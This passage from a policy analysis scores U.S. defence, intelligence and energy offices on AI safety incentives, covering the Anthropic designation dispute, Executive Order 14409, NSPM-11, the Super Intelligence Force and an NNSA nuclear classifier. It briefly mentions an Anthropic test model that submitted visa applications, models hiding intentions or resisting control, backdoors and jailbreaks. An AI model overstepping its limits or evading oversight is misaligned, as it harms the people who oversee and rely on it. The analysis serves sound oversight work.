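This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition, but it is a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk. The California court found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Amodei had also confirmed that he had no objection to the operation in question. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed him about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

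The argument also holds only if the law already covers what a safety advocate would worry about. A lawful use can still be a bad idea because the model isn't reliable enough. Testers normally judge whether a system is ready for combat, but the Pentagon was dismissing a supplier's warning about readiness less than a year after halving its own operational test office.

Two courts have reached different results, partly because they were applying different laws:

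| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute on sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Was bad intent necessary? | The company had to pose a threat of sabotage or subversion | No; "manipulating" how the product works was enough |
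| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. They accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch. But they reasoned that it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its terms, and that Anthropic's replacement would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

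A week after the first ruling, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the Commerce Secretary (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

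A possible safety partner can learn more from what the Pentagon did than from the legal outcome, because both courts described much the same conduct. The Pentagon's leaders treated a supplier's refusal to support two uses as a threat, and they tried to punish the company well beyond the contract in question. An outside adviser has less at stake than a supplier, since it has no products to ban. But the same leaders would probably have little patience with an adviser that opposed a deployment they wanted. The episode is much weaker evidence about testers or DARPA's programme managers, who played no visible part in it.

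### The scores and who can change them

| Office | Tasking | Measure of success | Frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and AI Office | −1 (A) | −1 (B) | 0 (B) |
| Research and engineering under secretary | −1 (A) | −1 (B) | 0 (B) |
| Operational test office | +1 (A) | +1 (A) | 0 (A) |
| DARPA as a whole | −1 (B) | 0 (C) | 0 (C) |
| DARPA's SABER programme | +1 (B) | +1 (B) | 0 (C) |
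| AI Futures Steering Committee | −1 (A) | 0 (A) | 0 (A) |

The Chief Digital and AI Office gets an A for its tasking evidence because it has spent money on fielding AI, and Michael's office gets an A for its conduct towards Anthropic. Only the operational test office and SABER score positively on the first two tests.

SABER's result depends heavily on Michael, who oversees both DARPA and the Chief Digital and AI Office and wrote the memo that justified Anthropic's designation. He could end the programme or direct its red team to attack rivals' systems without Congress changing any law.

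The operational test office has more protection. Its director needs Senate confirmation and reports to Congress as well as to Hegseth, and only Congress can repeal the office's legal duties. Hegseth can still decide how many people carry out those duties, so a partner should watch the office's staffing and the number of AI systems it tests.

The committee's prospects depend mostly on the deputy secretary, who co-chairs it and also receives the monthly reports on how fast AI projects are moving. The public part of the January 2027 report should show whether he has used the committee to set any conditions on deployment.

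## Applying the tests to the intelligence agencies

The NSA is the hardest government agency to score, because it both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. Its director is the National Manager for National Security Systems, the computers that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. A June 2026 memorandum strengthened this role, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026). The director can now use the NSA's full technical power to defend these systems, and a revived committee can issue binding security directives to everyone who owns or operates one. Because CISA's directives don't reach military or intelligence systems, the NSA is the main defender of those systems.

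The same director oversees the interception of foreign communications, which often involves hacking, and leads U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The best argument for keeping hacking and defence together is that they share skills. People who break into foreign networks know which defences fail, and people who defend American networks see what foreign spies are trying. The multitask model suggests that defence may be neglected, because the defenders' best result is that nothing happens, while the hackers produce intelligence that presidents and generals can read.

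In 2017, senior intelligence officials told Reuters that about 90% of federal spending on cyber programmes went to offensive work, including spying. That figure is old and covers the whole government, but the NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders have little other evidence.

### From one merger to five centres

In December 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, a panel appointed by President Obama recommended turning the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Pentagon. Instead, in 2016, the NSA merged that directorate with signals intelligence under a plan called NSA21. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that current and former officials consider the merger a failure that created more bureaucratic confusion.

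Paul Nakasone, who became director in 2018, partly reversed it. His Cybersecurity Directorate opened in October 2019 and gave the defensive mission its own leader again. Three months later, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital signatures, and took public credit for such a report for the first time. In 2023 Nakasone added the AI Security Center, which helps protect AI systems used by the military and its contractors. He placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private companies.

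The current director, General Joshua Rudd, told the workforce about another reorganisation in September 2026. It replaces the existing directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials expected the changes to begin in October. A former official told Matishak that the centres should be fully operational by January.

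The plan has one promising feature for defence. Matishak's sources expect Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's elite hacking group, to join the global intelligence centre, which would put the best-known attackers and the cybersecurity staff under different chiefs. Holmström and Milgrom recommended separating tasks that compete for effort in this way. But all five chiefs answer to Rudd, who told senators in January that his "first priority is speed". The reorganisation is mainly meant to get intelligence to battlefields faster, so the chiefs who supply the battlefield will have many more measurable results than the chief who prevents break-ins.

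It is unclear from reports of the plan whether the AI centre will do defensive work, by looking for dangers in models, or mainly put models to use. The future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was also undecided in September, so it was unclear where the AI Security Center would be housed.

Spying on a rival is an ordinary job for an intelligence agency, so a centre for China is not in itself a pacing benchmark. It would become one if its leaders had to show that America was ahead. Beijing may not care about this distinction. Global Times' *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’* (2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who warned that American cyber infiltration could steadily erode mutual trust. The newspaper is state-run, and China spies on America too, but the reaction fits Jervis's point about visibility. A rival that sees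 a cybersecurity centre and a China centre under one general has little reason to treat the cybersecurity centre as purely defensive.

Nakasone, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, thinks the NSA overhaul is "probably needed" because cyberthreats are moving faster and competition in AI is growing. He also warns that its success will depend on execution and on a workforce under pressure from retirements (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

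### Which flaws the government keeps

Organisation charts show how the NSA arranges its two missions, but the *vulnerabilities equities process* is better evidence of which one takes priority, because it deals with cases where they conflict. When an agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, the government can report it so that the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign systems.

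Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they can't agree on what to do, an Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board weighs how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw against the flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws that the government has kept secret.

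The board includes the Commerce, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments as well as the spy agencies. This gives outsiders the kind of formal say that Biber suggested. But the charter has exceptions, including for flaws that the government bought or received under nondisclosure agreements.

In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the others before the NSA told them, and the NSA kept the rest secret for national security reasons.

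The figure can overstate how much the NSA favours defence. It leaves out any flaw that never went to review. If the NSA reviewed 100 flaws and disclosed 91, but held another 50 outside the review, it would have disclosed only 61% of the total. The figure also counts every flaw equally, although one in Windows matters far more than one in an obscure program.

The biggest problem is delay. Suppose the NSA reports 91 flaws after a week each and keeps the other 9 secret for a year. The delays add up to 637 days for the 91 flaws and 3,285 days for the other 9, so the 9% that the NSA keeps would account for 84% of the total time during which makers don't know about the flaws in their products.

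A flaw would count as a disclosure even if the NSA had exploited it for years before reporting it. This is roughly what happened with EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

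The Director of National Intelligence's office reported that agencies across the whole government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including 10 that they had considered but not disclosed in earlier years. Those 10 disclosures show that the yearly reviews sometimes change a decision. But the report didn't say how many flaws the government kept, so readers can't work out the disclosure rate.

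AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because that case depends on nobody else finding them. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders find about 6% of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also in 2017, put the figure at 15–20%. At 6%, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years, and at 20% the chance is 33%. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would be 3%. An NSA that took defence seriously would therefore disclose flaws sooner as models improved, and publishing its average delay would show whether it did.

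### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA a new role in judging AI models. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of its clauses are defensive:

| Clause | Who acts | What the order requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | Committee on National Security Systems; the Pentagon | Give priority to defending their own systems | 2 July |
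| 2(c) | CISA | Issue directives to protect civilian agencies and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA among those consulted | Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches | 2 July |
| 2(e), 2(f) | Budget and personnel offices | Look for grant money for detecting flaws; widen hiring of security specialists | 2 July; 1 August |
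| 3(a) | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities | 1 August |
| 3(b) | The same agencies | Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | 1 August |
| 3(c) | – | Rules out reading section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing | – |
| 4 | Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking | None |

The clearinghouse could be one of the most useful parts of the order, because it is meant to find flaws and get patches to the people who need them. But it also creates a conflict for the NSA, which will help set up a clearinghouse that handles many unpatched flaws. The order doesn't mention the equities process or bar the NSA's hackers from using what the clearinghouse learns. A company that contributes its own flaws would be right to ask for a written rule against that use.

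Clause 3(a) lets the NSA director decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, which is the order's largest gap for people worried about loss of control. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen, or could hide its intentions from its developers, would fall outside the definition.

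Under clause 3(b), developers can ask whether a model in development meets the threshold. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only two days and still comply with the order. But the timing is good for testing, because the government gets access before the other partners do. The clause also allows conditions on confidentiality and use, so a developer could let the NSA test a model for dangers while forbidding its use in operations.

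Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. So although the NSA can label a model as dangerous, the order gives it no power to delay the model's release or demand changes. The agency isn't a gatekeeper under the third test, because its access is voluntary and covers models rather than chips.

### The tester is also a customer

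The NSA had a role in testing models before this order. In 2024 President Biden told it to develop fast classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, in coordination with the Commerce Department's testing centre. The 2026 order made the NSA responsible for deciding which models count as frontier models and left the Commerce Department with a consulting role through NIST.

The NSA knows how real attacks work, which is a good reason to have it run the benchmark. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes sense, because a public one could teach attackers the same techniques and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. But the NSA now helps to set the standard, decides which models meet it and wants to use the models itself. It could push for a low threshold to get more models early, or a high one to spare a favoured supplier from scrutiny. Outsiders couldn't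 tell either choice from an honest judgement because the benchmark is secret. An independent reviewer with security clearance could check past decisions without revealing the test.

The administration has not published the framework that was due in August. By the end of that month the government had a voluntary testing programme, with the NSA taking a key role. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. A tester could reasonably want this access, since a model the NSA never sees could be the dangerous one, but a spy agency looking for better tools would want it too.

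Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that, according to sources, the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two accounts are compatible if Commerce runs the process and the NSA supplies the secret benchmark. Without the framework, outsiders can't confirm who makes the final decision, or whether the NSA is allowed to keep using a model after the test.

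Despite its new power, the NSA also can't count on access to the strongest models, which it is supposed to judge. Parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 only weeks after the order. Developers can decline to take part, and the White House can cut off a model.

### A memo for speed and control

Three days after the order, President Trump signed a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This comes close to the decisive strategic advantage that worries Patell and Guest, and the memo contains nothing to reassure rivals about how America would use its advantage.

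The memo also says agencies must prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability here means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is very close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. But the research must serve "mission requirements", and a method for making a model reliably obey an intelligence officer would meet them whether or not the officer's aims were safe.

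The memo also tells the NSA, through the AI Security Center, to partner with willing companies to protect the most advanced American models from theft. The partnerships could include joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, better security at data centres and security research that companies can't do alone. Protecting models from theft preserves an American lead, but it has no pacing benchmark, because the centre succeeds if nobody steals a model, even if China builds a better one itself. The work also keeps dangerous models away from criminals, so a safety group might support it even if the group didn't care which country was ahead.

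Commentators read the June documents in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memo as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes both documents as signs of more caution after a period in which the administration left developers fairly free to do as they chose. Small Wars Journal compares the memo with the Biden-era policy it replaced, which restricted agencies more, while Klare compares the administration with its own first year. Small Wars Journal has the better reading of what agencies must do, because most of the memo's deadlines concern getting, using or sharing AI. The order supports Klare more, since it at least gives the government a way to examine a model before release.

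The memo could also turn the NSA into an operator. It called for a plan, due by early September, to give every part of the national security establishment enough computing power, including new high-security facilities for AI and a test range. The NSA's director helped write the plan. The agency's data centre in Utah reportedly has about 65 megawatts of power, several times what 7,000 B200 chips, the operator threshold, would need. But the power supply doesn't show which chips are inside, and the facility is older and may mostly store data. So the NSA scores 0 on frontier compute for now, with a large allowance for secrecy.

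### The national intelligence director's conflict

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and oversees the estimates presidents use to judge what rivals can do. Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has held the job since the summer of 2026. NSPM-11 gives his office both defensive tasks and tasks that speed up the AI race. The office must speed up the purchase of new models, but also help write a strategy for managing AI risk and develop standard methods for testing AI systems. It must also give priority to collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens American security or "strategic competitiveness".

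Good estimates of Chinese AI would improve safety. They could prevent another false alarm like the missile gap, provided that analysts were accountable for their accuracy and felt free to report that China was behind. Recent events give some reason to doubt that they would feel free. In May 2025 Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the most important estimates, weeks after it had contradicted the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, but analysts could easily have concluded that their findings had to suit the administration.

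Clayton's own position creates another conflict of interest. In October President Trump put him in charge of a task force whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, so the official who reports on China's progress is now also responsible for staying ahead of it. The Air Force had much the same conflict during the missile gap. Analysts can guess which conclusion would be useful even if Clayton doesn't want a particular one.

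His office also has a research arm, IARPA, which works much like DARPA. Its TrojAI programme, begun in 2019, funded methods for detecting hidden backdoors that make an AI model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. A programme like this could score far better than the office above it, as SABER does at the Pentagon.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, with Clayton as chair. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, the previous AI czar,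 are to advise it. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Neither the chair nor any vice chair comes from CISA or CAISSI.

The members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules could slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the view that "we need to win".

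Clayton's statements are similar. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview that Riley quotes. He also rejected the coordinated slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed in September to give developers more time to evaluate new models, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported. Coming second could be dangerous if the winner were hostile, but Clayton leaves out the risk of coming first with a system that nobody can control, which was Amodei's reason for wanting more time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that thinks this way has a high *e* and spends little of its lead on safety.

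The charter is more balanced than the speeches. It requires the task force to plan responses to AI-enabled threats to society, "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". The charter's adoption on 15 October gave the task force 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, is due by the end of that period, 12 February 2027.

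At its first meeting, the force also agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could fill the gap left by the NSA's purely cyber benchmark, because it seems to include models that escape or resist control.

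The force has already put some pressure on developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

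Early reports of failures would help the government a great deal. But Michael is an awkward person to receive them, because a company that admits a model misbehaved would be giving evidence to an official who already tried to punish one developer in the Anthropic dispute. In aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential safety reports, which avoids a similar problem because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. The force could do the same by sending the reports to an office with no role in buying models.

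Stan reports, citing a White House account, that no new laws or rules came up at the first meeting. The force plans to rely on existing law, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). Kupor and other officials argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can be as powerful as government oversight, because of securities law. Their reasoning is presumably that a company could face a fraud case if it told investors its models were under control after an auditor had reported otherwise. That is a real incentive, and Clayton knows this area of law well, but securities law protects investors better than it protects anyone else. A company that disclosed a serious danger and went ahead anyway could meet its disclosure duty while leaving the public exposed.

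Outsiders can give the force their views, since President Trump said it would consult public interest groups, religious organisations, consumers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). In early December, about ten weeks remained before the deadline.

### Scores by office

The NSA scores −1 on tasking because its leadership is responsible for both missions and no public document shows that its cybersecurity chief can stop the agency from deploying an AI system. It scores 0 on the second test because the director is responsible both for the security of government systems and for carrying out a memo that requires an advantage over adversaries. The cybersecurity centre and the AI Security Center score higher because their work is defensive and doesn't depend on a rival's progress. Their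 scores are provisional until the reorganisation is finished. The new AI centre gets no score until the NSA publishes its mandate.

Clayton's office and the Super Intelligence Force both score −1 on tasking for the same reason as the NSA's leadership. The force has to promote American leadership and plan for threats, but it has no visible budget or power to stop a deployment. It scores 0 on the second test because its charter requires plans against threats without setting a target for beating a rival. Its leaders' statements would justify a −1, but the charter takes precedence over them. The February report could raise or lower the score on this test.

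| Office | Tasking | Measure of success | Frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA leadership | −1 (B) | 0 (B) | 0 (B) |
| NSA cybersecurity centre | +1 (B) | +1 (B) | 0 (B) |
| NSA AI Security Center | +1 (B) | +1 (B) | 0 (B) |
| NSA foreign hacking group | −1 (C) | 0 (C) | 0 (C) |
| NSA's new AI centre | No score yet | No score yet | No score yet |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | −1 (B) | 0 (B) | 0 (B) |
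| Super Intelligence Force | −1 (B) | 0 (B) | 0 (B) |

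## Applying the tests to the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy designs nuclear weapons and also works to stop others from learning how. Its AI work has a similar split. The science side runs the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to speed up research. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal and fights proliferation, has tested whether AI models reveal weapons knowledge.

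### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register, he says America is in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, from which the department's laboratories grew. In 2024, the US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project to pursue AGI. The Genesis order is mostly about using AI in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials, but a rival could easily miss the difference.

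The order creates the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to connect the department's supercomputers and rented cloud computing with federal scientific data, models trained for particular sciences, AI agents that plan experiments and robotic laboratories that carry them out. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
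| 22 February | Identify the computing resources available |
| 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 22 July | Review laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments |
| 21 August | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 24 November | Report to the president, then do so every year |

The Genesis Mission has moved quickly. By October 2026 it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). A $293 million funding call in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The number of challenges has grown from 26 to 33, and partners have pledged or supplied $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, counted more than 340 members in the mission's consortium, including 157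 companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who leads the mission overall, put federal commitments at more than $5 billion.

One of the challenges is to detect biological threats early and trace their source, which is defensive work that a safety group might support. Another is to design weapons systems faster. But the mission's central order is to achieve "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and nobody in it has a visible duty to slow AI down. The funding supports that order, so the mission scores −1 (A) on tasking.

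The score on the second test is less obvious. The order's opening would justify a −1, but the yearly report to the president has to cover the platform's condition, users, partnerships and scientific results, not America's position against China. The mission's main goal is to double American scientific productivity within a decade, which it could achieve even if China did the same. Its leaders aren't held accountable for avoiding harm either, so the score is 0 (B).

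Genesis may do less for the most capable general models than its language suggests, since much of the help goes from AI companies to the government. But the federal datasets, which the order describes as the largest such collection in the world, could change that. The order directs Wright to draw up data-use and model-sharing agreements with outside partners. If those agreements let developers train their general models on the data, the mission could speed up frontier AI development without buying more chips. It's worth reading the terms before joining a project.

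A safety group should also ask where a project's money came from. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### The machines and who decides what runs on them

The department has a few very large computers and plans for more:

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Who pays | Status |
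|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA | Shared with NVIDIA and Oracle | Planned |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA | Shared with NVIDIA and Oracle | Planned |
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel | Department | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD | Shared with AMD | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, no figure given | Department | Due in 2028 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | About 44,000 AMD | NNSA | Running |
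| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA, no figure given | NNSA | Planned |

Equinox appears to be late. NVIDIA (2025) expected it in the first half of 2026, but Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both Argonne machines as still in planning. The department's November fact sheet also calls Lux the first AI supercomputer that the mission has deployed. NNSA (2026) announced plans for Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build Mission and Vision.

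Press releases make these machines look more powerful than they are for training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives Solstice and Equinox a combined speed of up to 2,200 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). That is nearly nine times what 110,000 B200 chips could do in the 16-bit format used earlier. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, Lux peaks at 40 exaflops in a 4-bit format and 20 in an 8-bit one, which implies about 10 in the 16-bit format. Lux is therefore equivalent to roughly 4,400 B200s, well short of the operator threshold of 7,000.

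None of the machines now running could match Grok 4's training run in 90 days. El Capitan comes closest. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a benchmark speed of 16.7 exaflops on AI work, which over 90 days would give about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of Grok 4's total. Solstice could exceed Grok 4's total in the same time if it is built and used entirely to train one model. By then, companies will probably have completed even larger training runs, so the department could at best train a model that would have led in 2025.

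But the operator threshold is only a tenth of Grok 4's run, and El Capitan would pass it even at half its benchmark speed. Aurora reached 11.6 exaflops on the same benchmark. At half that speed, it would just miss the threshold alone but pass it together with the mission's share of Lux. Both the Genesis Mission and the NNSA's weapons programme are therefore operators.

Access to the machines varies. Aurora is open to researchers around the world, and a competition called INCITE awards up to 60% of its computing time. El Capitan mainly runs classified weapons simulations, so outsiders are unlikely to get to use it. For Solstice, the Department of Energy promised "shared computing power between government and industry" but didn't say how it would be divided. It also said researchers would use Solstice and Equinox to train "new frontier models" for open science.

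Lux has the clearest published rule. Oak Ridge runs the machine for the department, and the Genesis Mission gets half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year (one node-hour is an hour on a group of eight chips). AMD and paying customers use the rest. Customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. At 40% utilisation, that is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. So a safety organisation with enough money could run serious experiments on a government machine without joining the mission.

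Discovery will have no such arrangement with a company because, according to MeriTalk, the department is buying it through its traditional procurement model. The department will therefore have more freedom to decide who uses it. A binding rule giving safety researchers a fixed share of Discovery or Lux would raise the compute score of the facility that runs them from −1 to 0.

### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

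The NNSA employs people who know which information would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and AI developers mostly don't. Much of that knowledge is classified, so a company can't write a good test by itself. It also can't easily hand over its users' conversations for officials to check.

Anthropic and the NNSA got around both problems without having to exchange classified documents or private conversations. NNSA experts spent about a year probing Claude for dangerous answers, then listed indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or history, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used the list to generate artificial prompts and trained a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA checked the labels on the test prompts.

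Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The only errors were therefore missed weapons queries. Since these were 5.2% of the weapons queries but 3.8% of all prompts, weapons queries must have made up nearly three-quarters of the test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless.

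The absence of false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but the true rate could still be 3% or more. Real users hardly ever ask how to build a bomb, so nearly all conversations are harmless, and even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms per million of them. The misses are also harder to judge than the percentage suggests, because someone who finds a wording that gets past the classifier can use it again. Anthropic has since used the classifier on Claude's real traffic, and its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes early results as good. Published error rates from that traffic would be more informative than the artificial test.

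This is still one of the best examples of a government office making AI safer. The NNSA supplied something that no company or think tank had, and the result went into daily use. Anthropic published the accuracy figures and planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own versions.

The weapons laboratories have also worked on biological risks. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how AI models might help people with biology laboratory tasks, including whether such help could be misused.

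It is less clear how much of the nuclear testing has continued in 2026. President Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's products came six months after the company announced the classifier. Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order could affect the joint work. The classifier doesn't need the government's permission, because it runs on Anthropic's own systems. But a 2026 model may be able to provide weapons knowledge that a 2025 model couldn't, and only people with clearances can properly check. CISA and parts of the NSA were using Anthropic's models again by the summer, so the order may not have ended the testing for good.

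The orders behind the testing have also weakened. The 2024 Biden policy that gave the NSA a role in testing models also required the Energy Department to develop fast tests for nuclear and radiological risks. NSPM-11 has replaced that policy, and the classified benchmark in the June 2026 order covers only cyber abilities. A group that wants to help the NNSA's testers should first ask which order the testers now work under and whether they have a budget for the work.

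### Testing the companies that supply the laboratory

A laboratory's experts might find that a new model gives away too much about weapons. The company that made the model may also supply the laboratory's AI tools. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists at all three weapons laboratories can use. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 24 organisations that signed agreements with the department to support Genesis.

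The companies that help pay for the computers have an indirect interest in the test results. NVIDIA has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Oracle rents computing to OpenAI. A finding that delayed a model could cost these partners money while Argonne was waiting for them to deliver Solstice. Nobody has shown that this has changed a test result. But a laboratory director can count new machines and pleased partners much more easily than weapons that nobody built, and the multitask model predicts that work that is harder to measure will be neglected.

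Testers are best placed to resist pressure when their findings concern nuclear secrets. Protecting those secrets is a legal duty and part of the laboratories' identity, so colleagues expect testers to catch leaks. A tester who reported that a model hid its intentions or sabotaged a task would have less protection, because no criminal law forbids that behavior and the laboratory might want to use the model anyway.

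The department could reduce the conflict by paying the testers from the NNSA's non-proliferation budget and letting them report bad results directly to CAISI or Congress. It could also publish what each company gives a laboratory. It could do all of this without giving up its partnerships.

### The scores

| Office | Tasking | Measure of success | Frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission leadership | −1 (A) | 0 (B) | −1 (A) |
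| Argonne and Oak Ridge computing facilities | −1 (B) | 0 (B) | −1 (A) |
| NNSA weapons programme | −1 (B) | 0 (C) | −1 (A) |
| NNSA nuclear-risk testers | +1 (A) | +1 (B) | 0 (C) |

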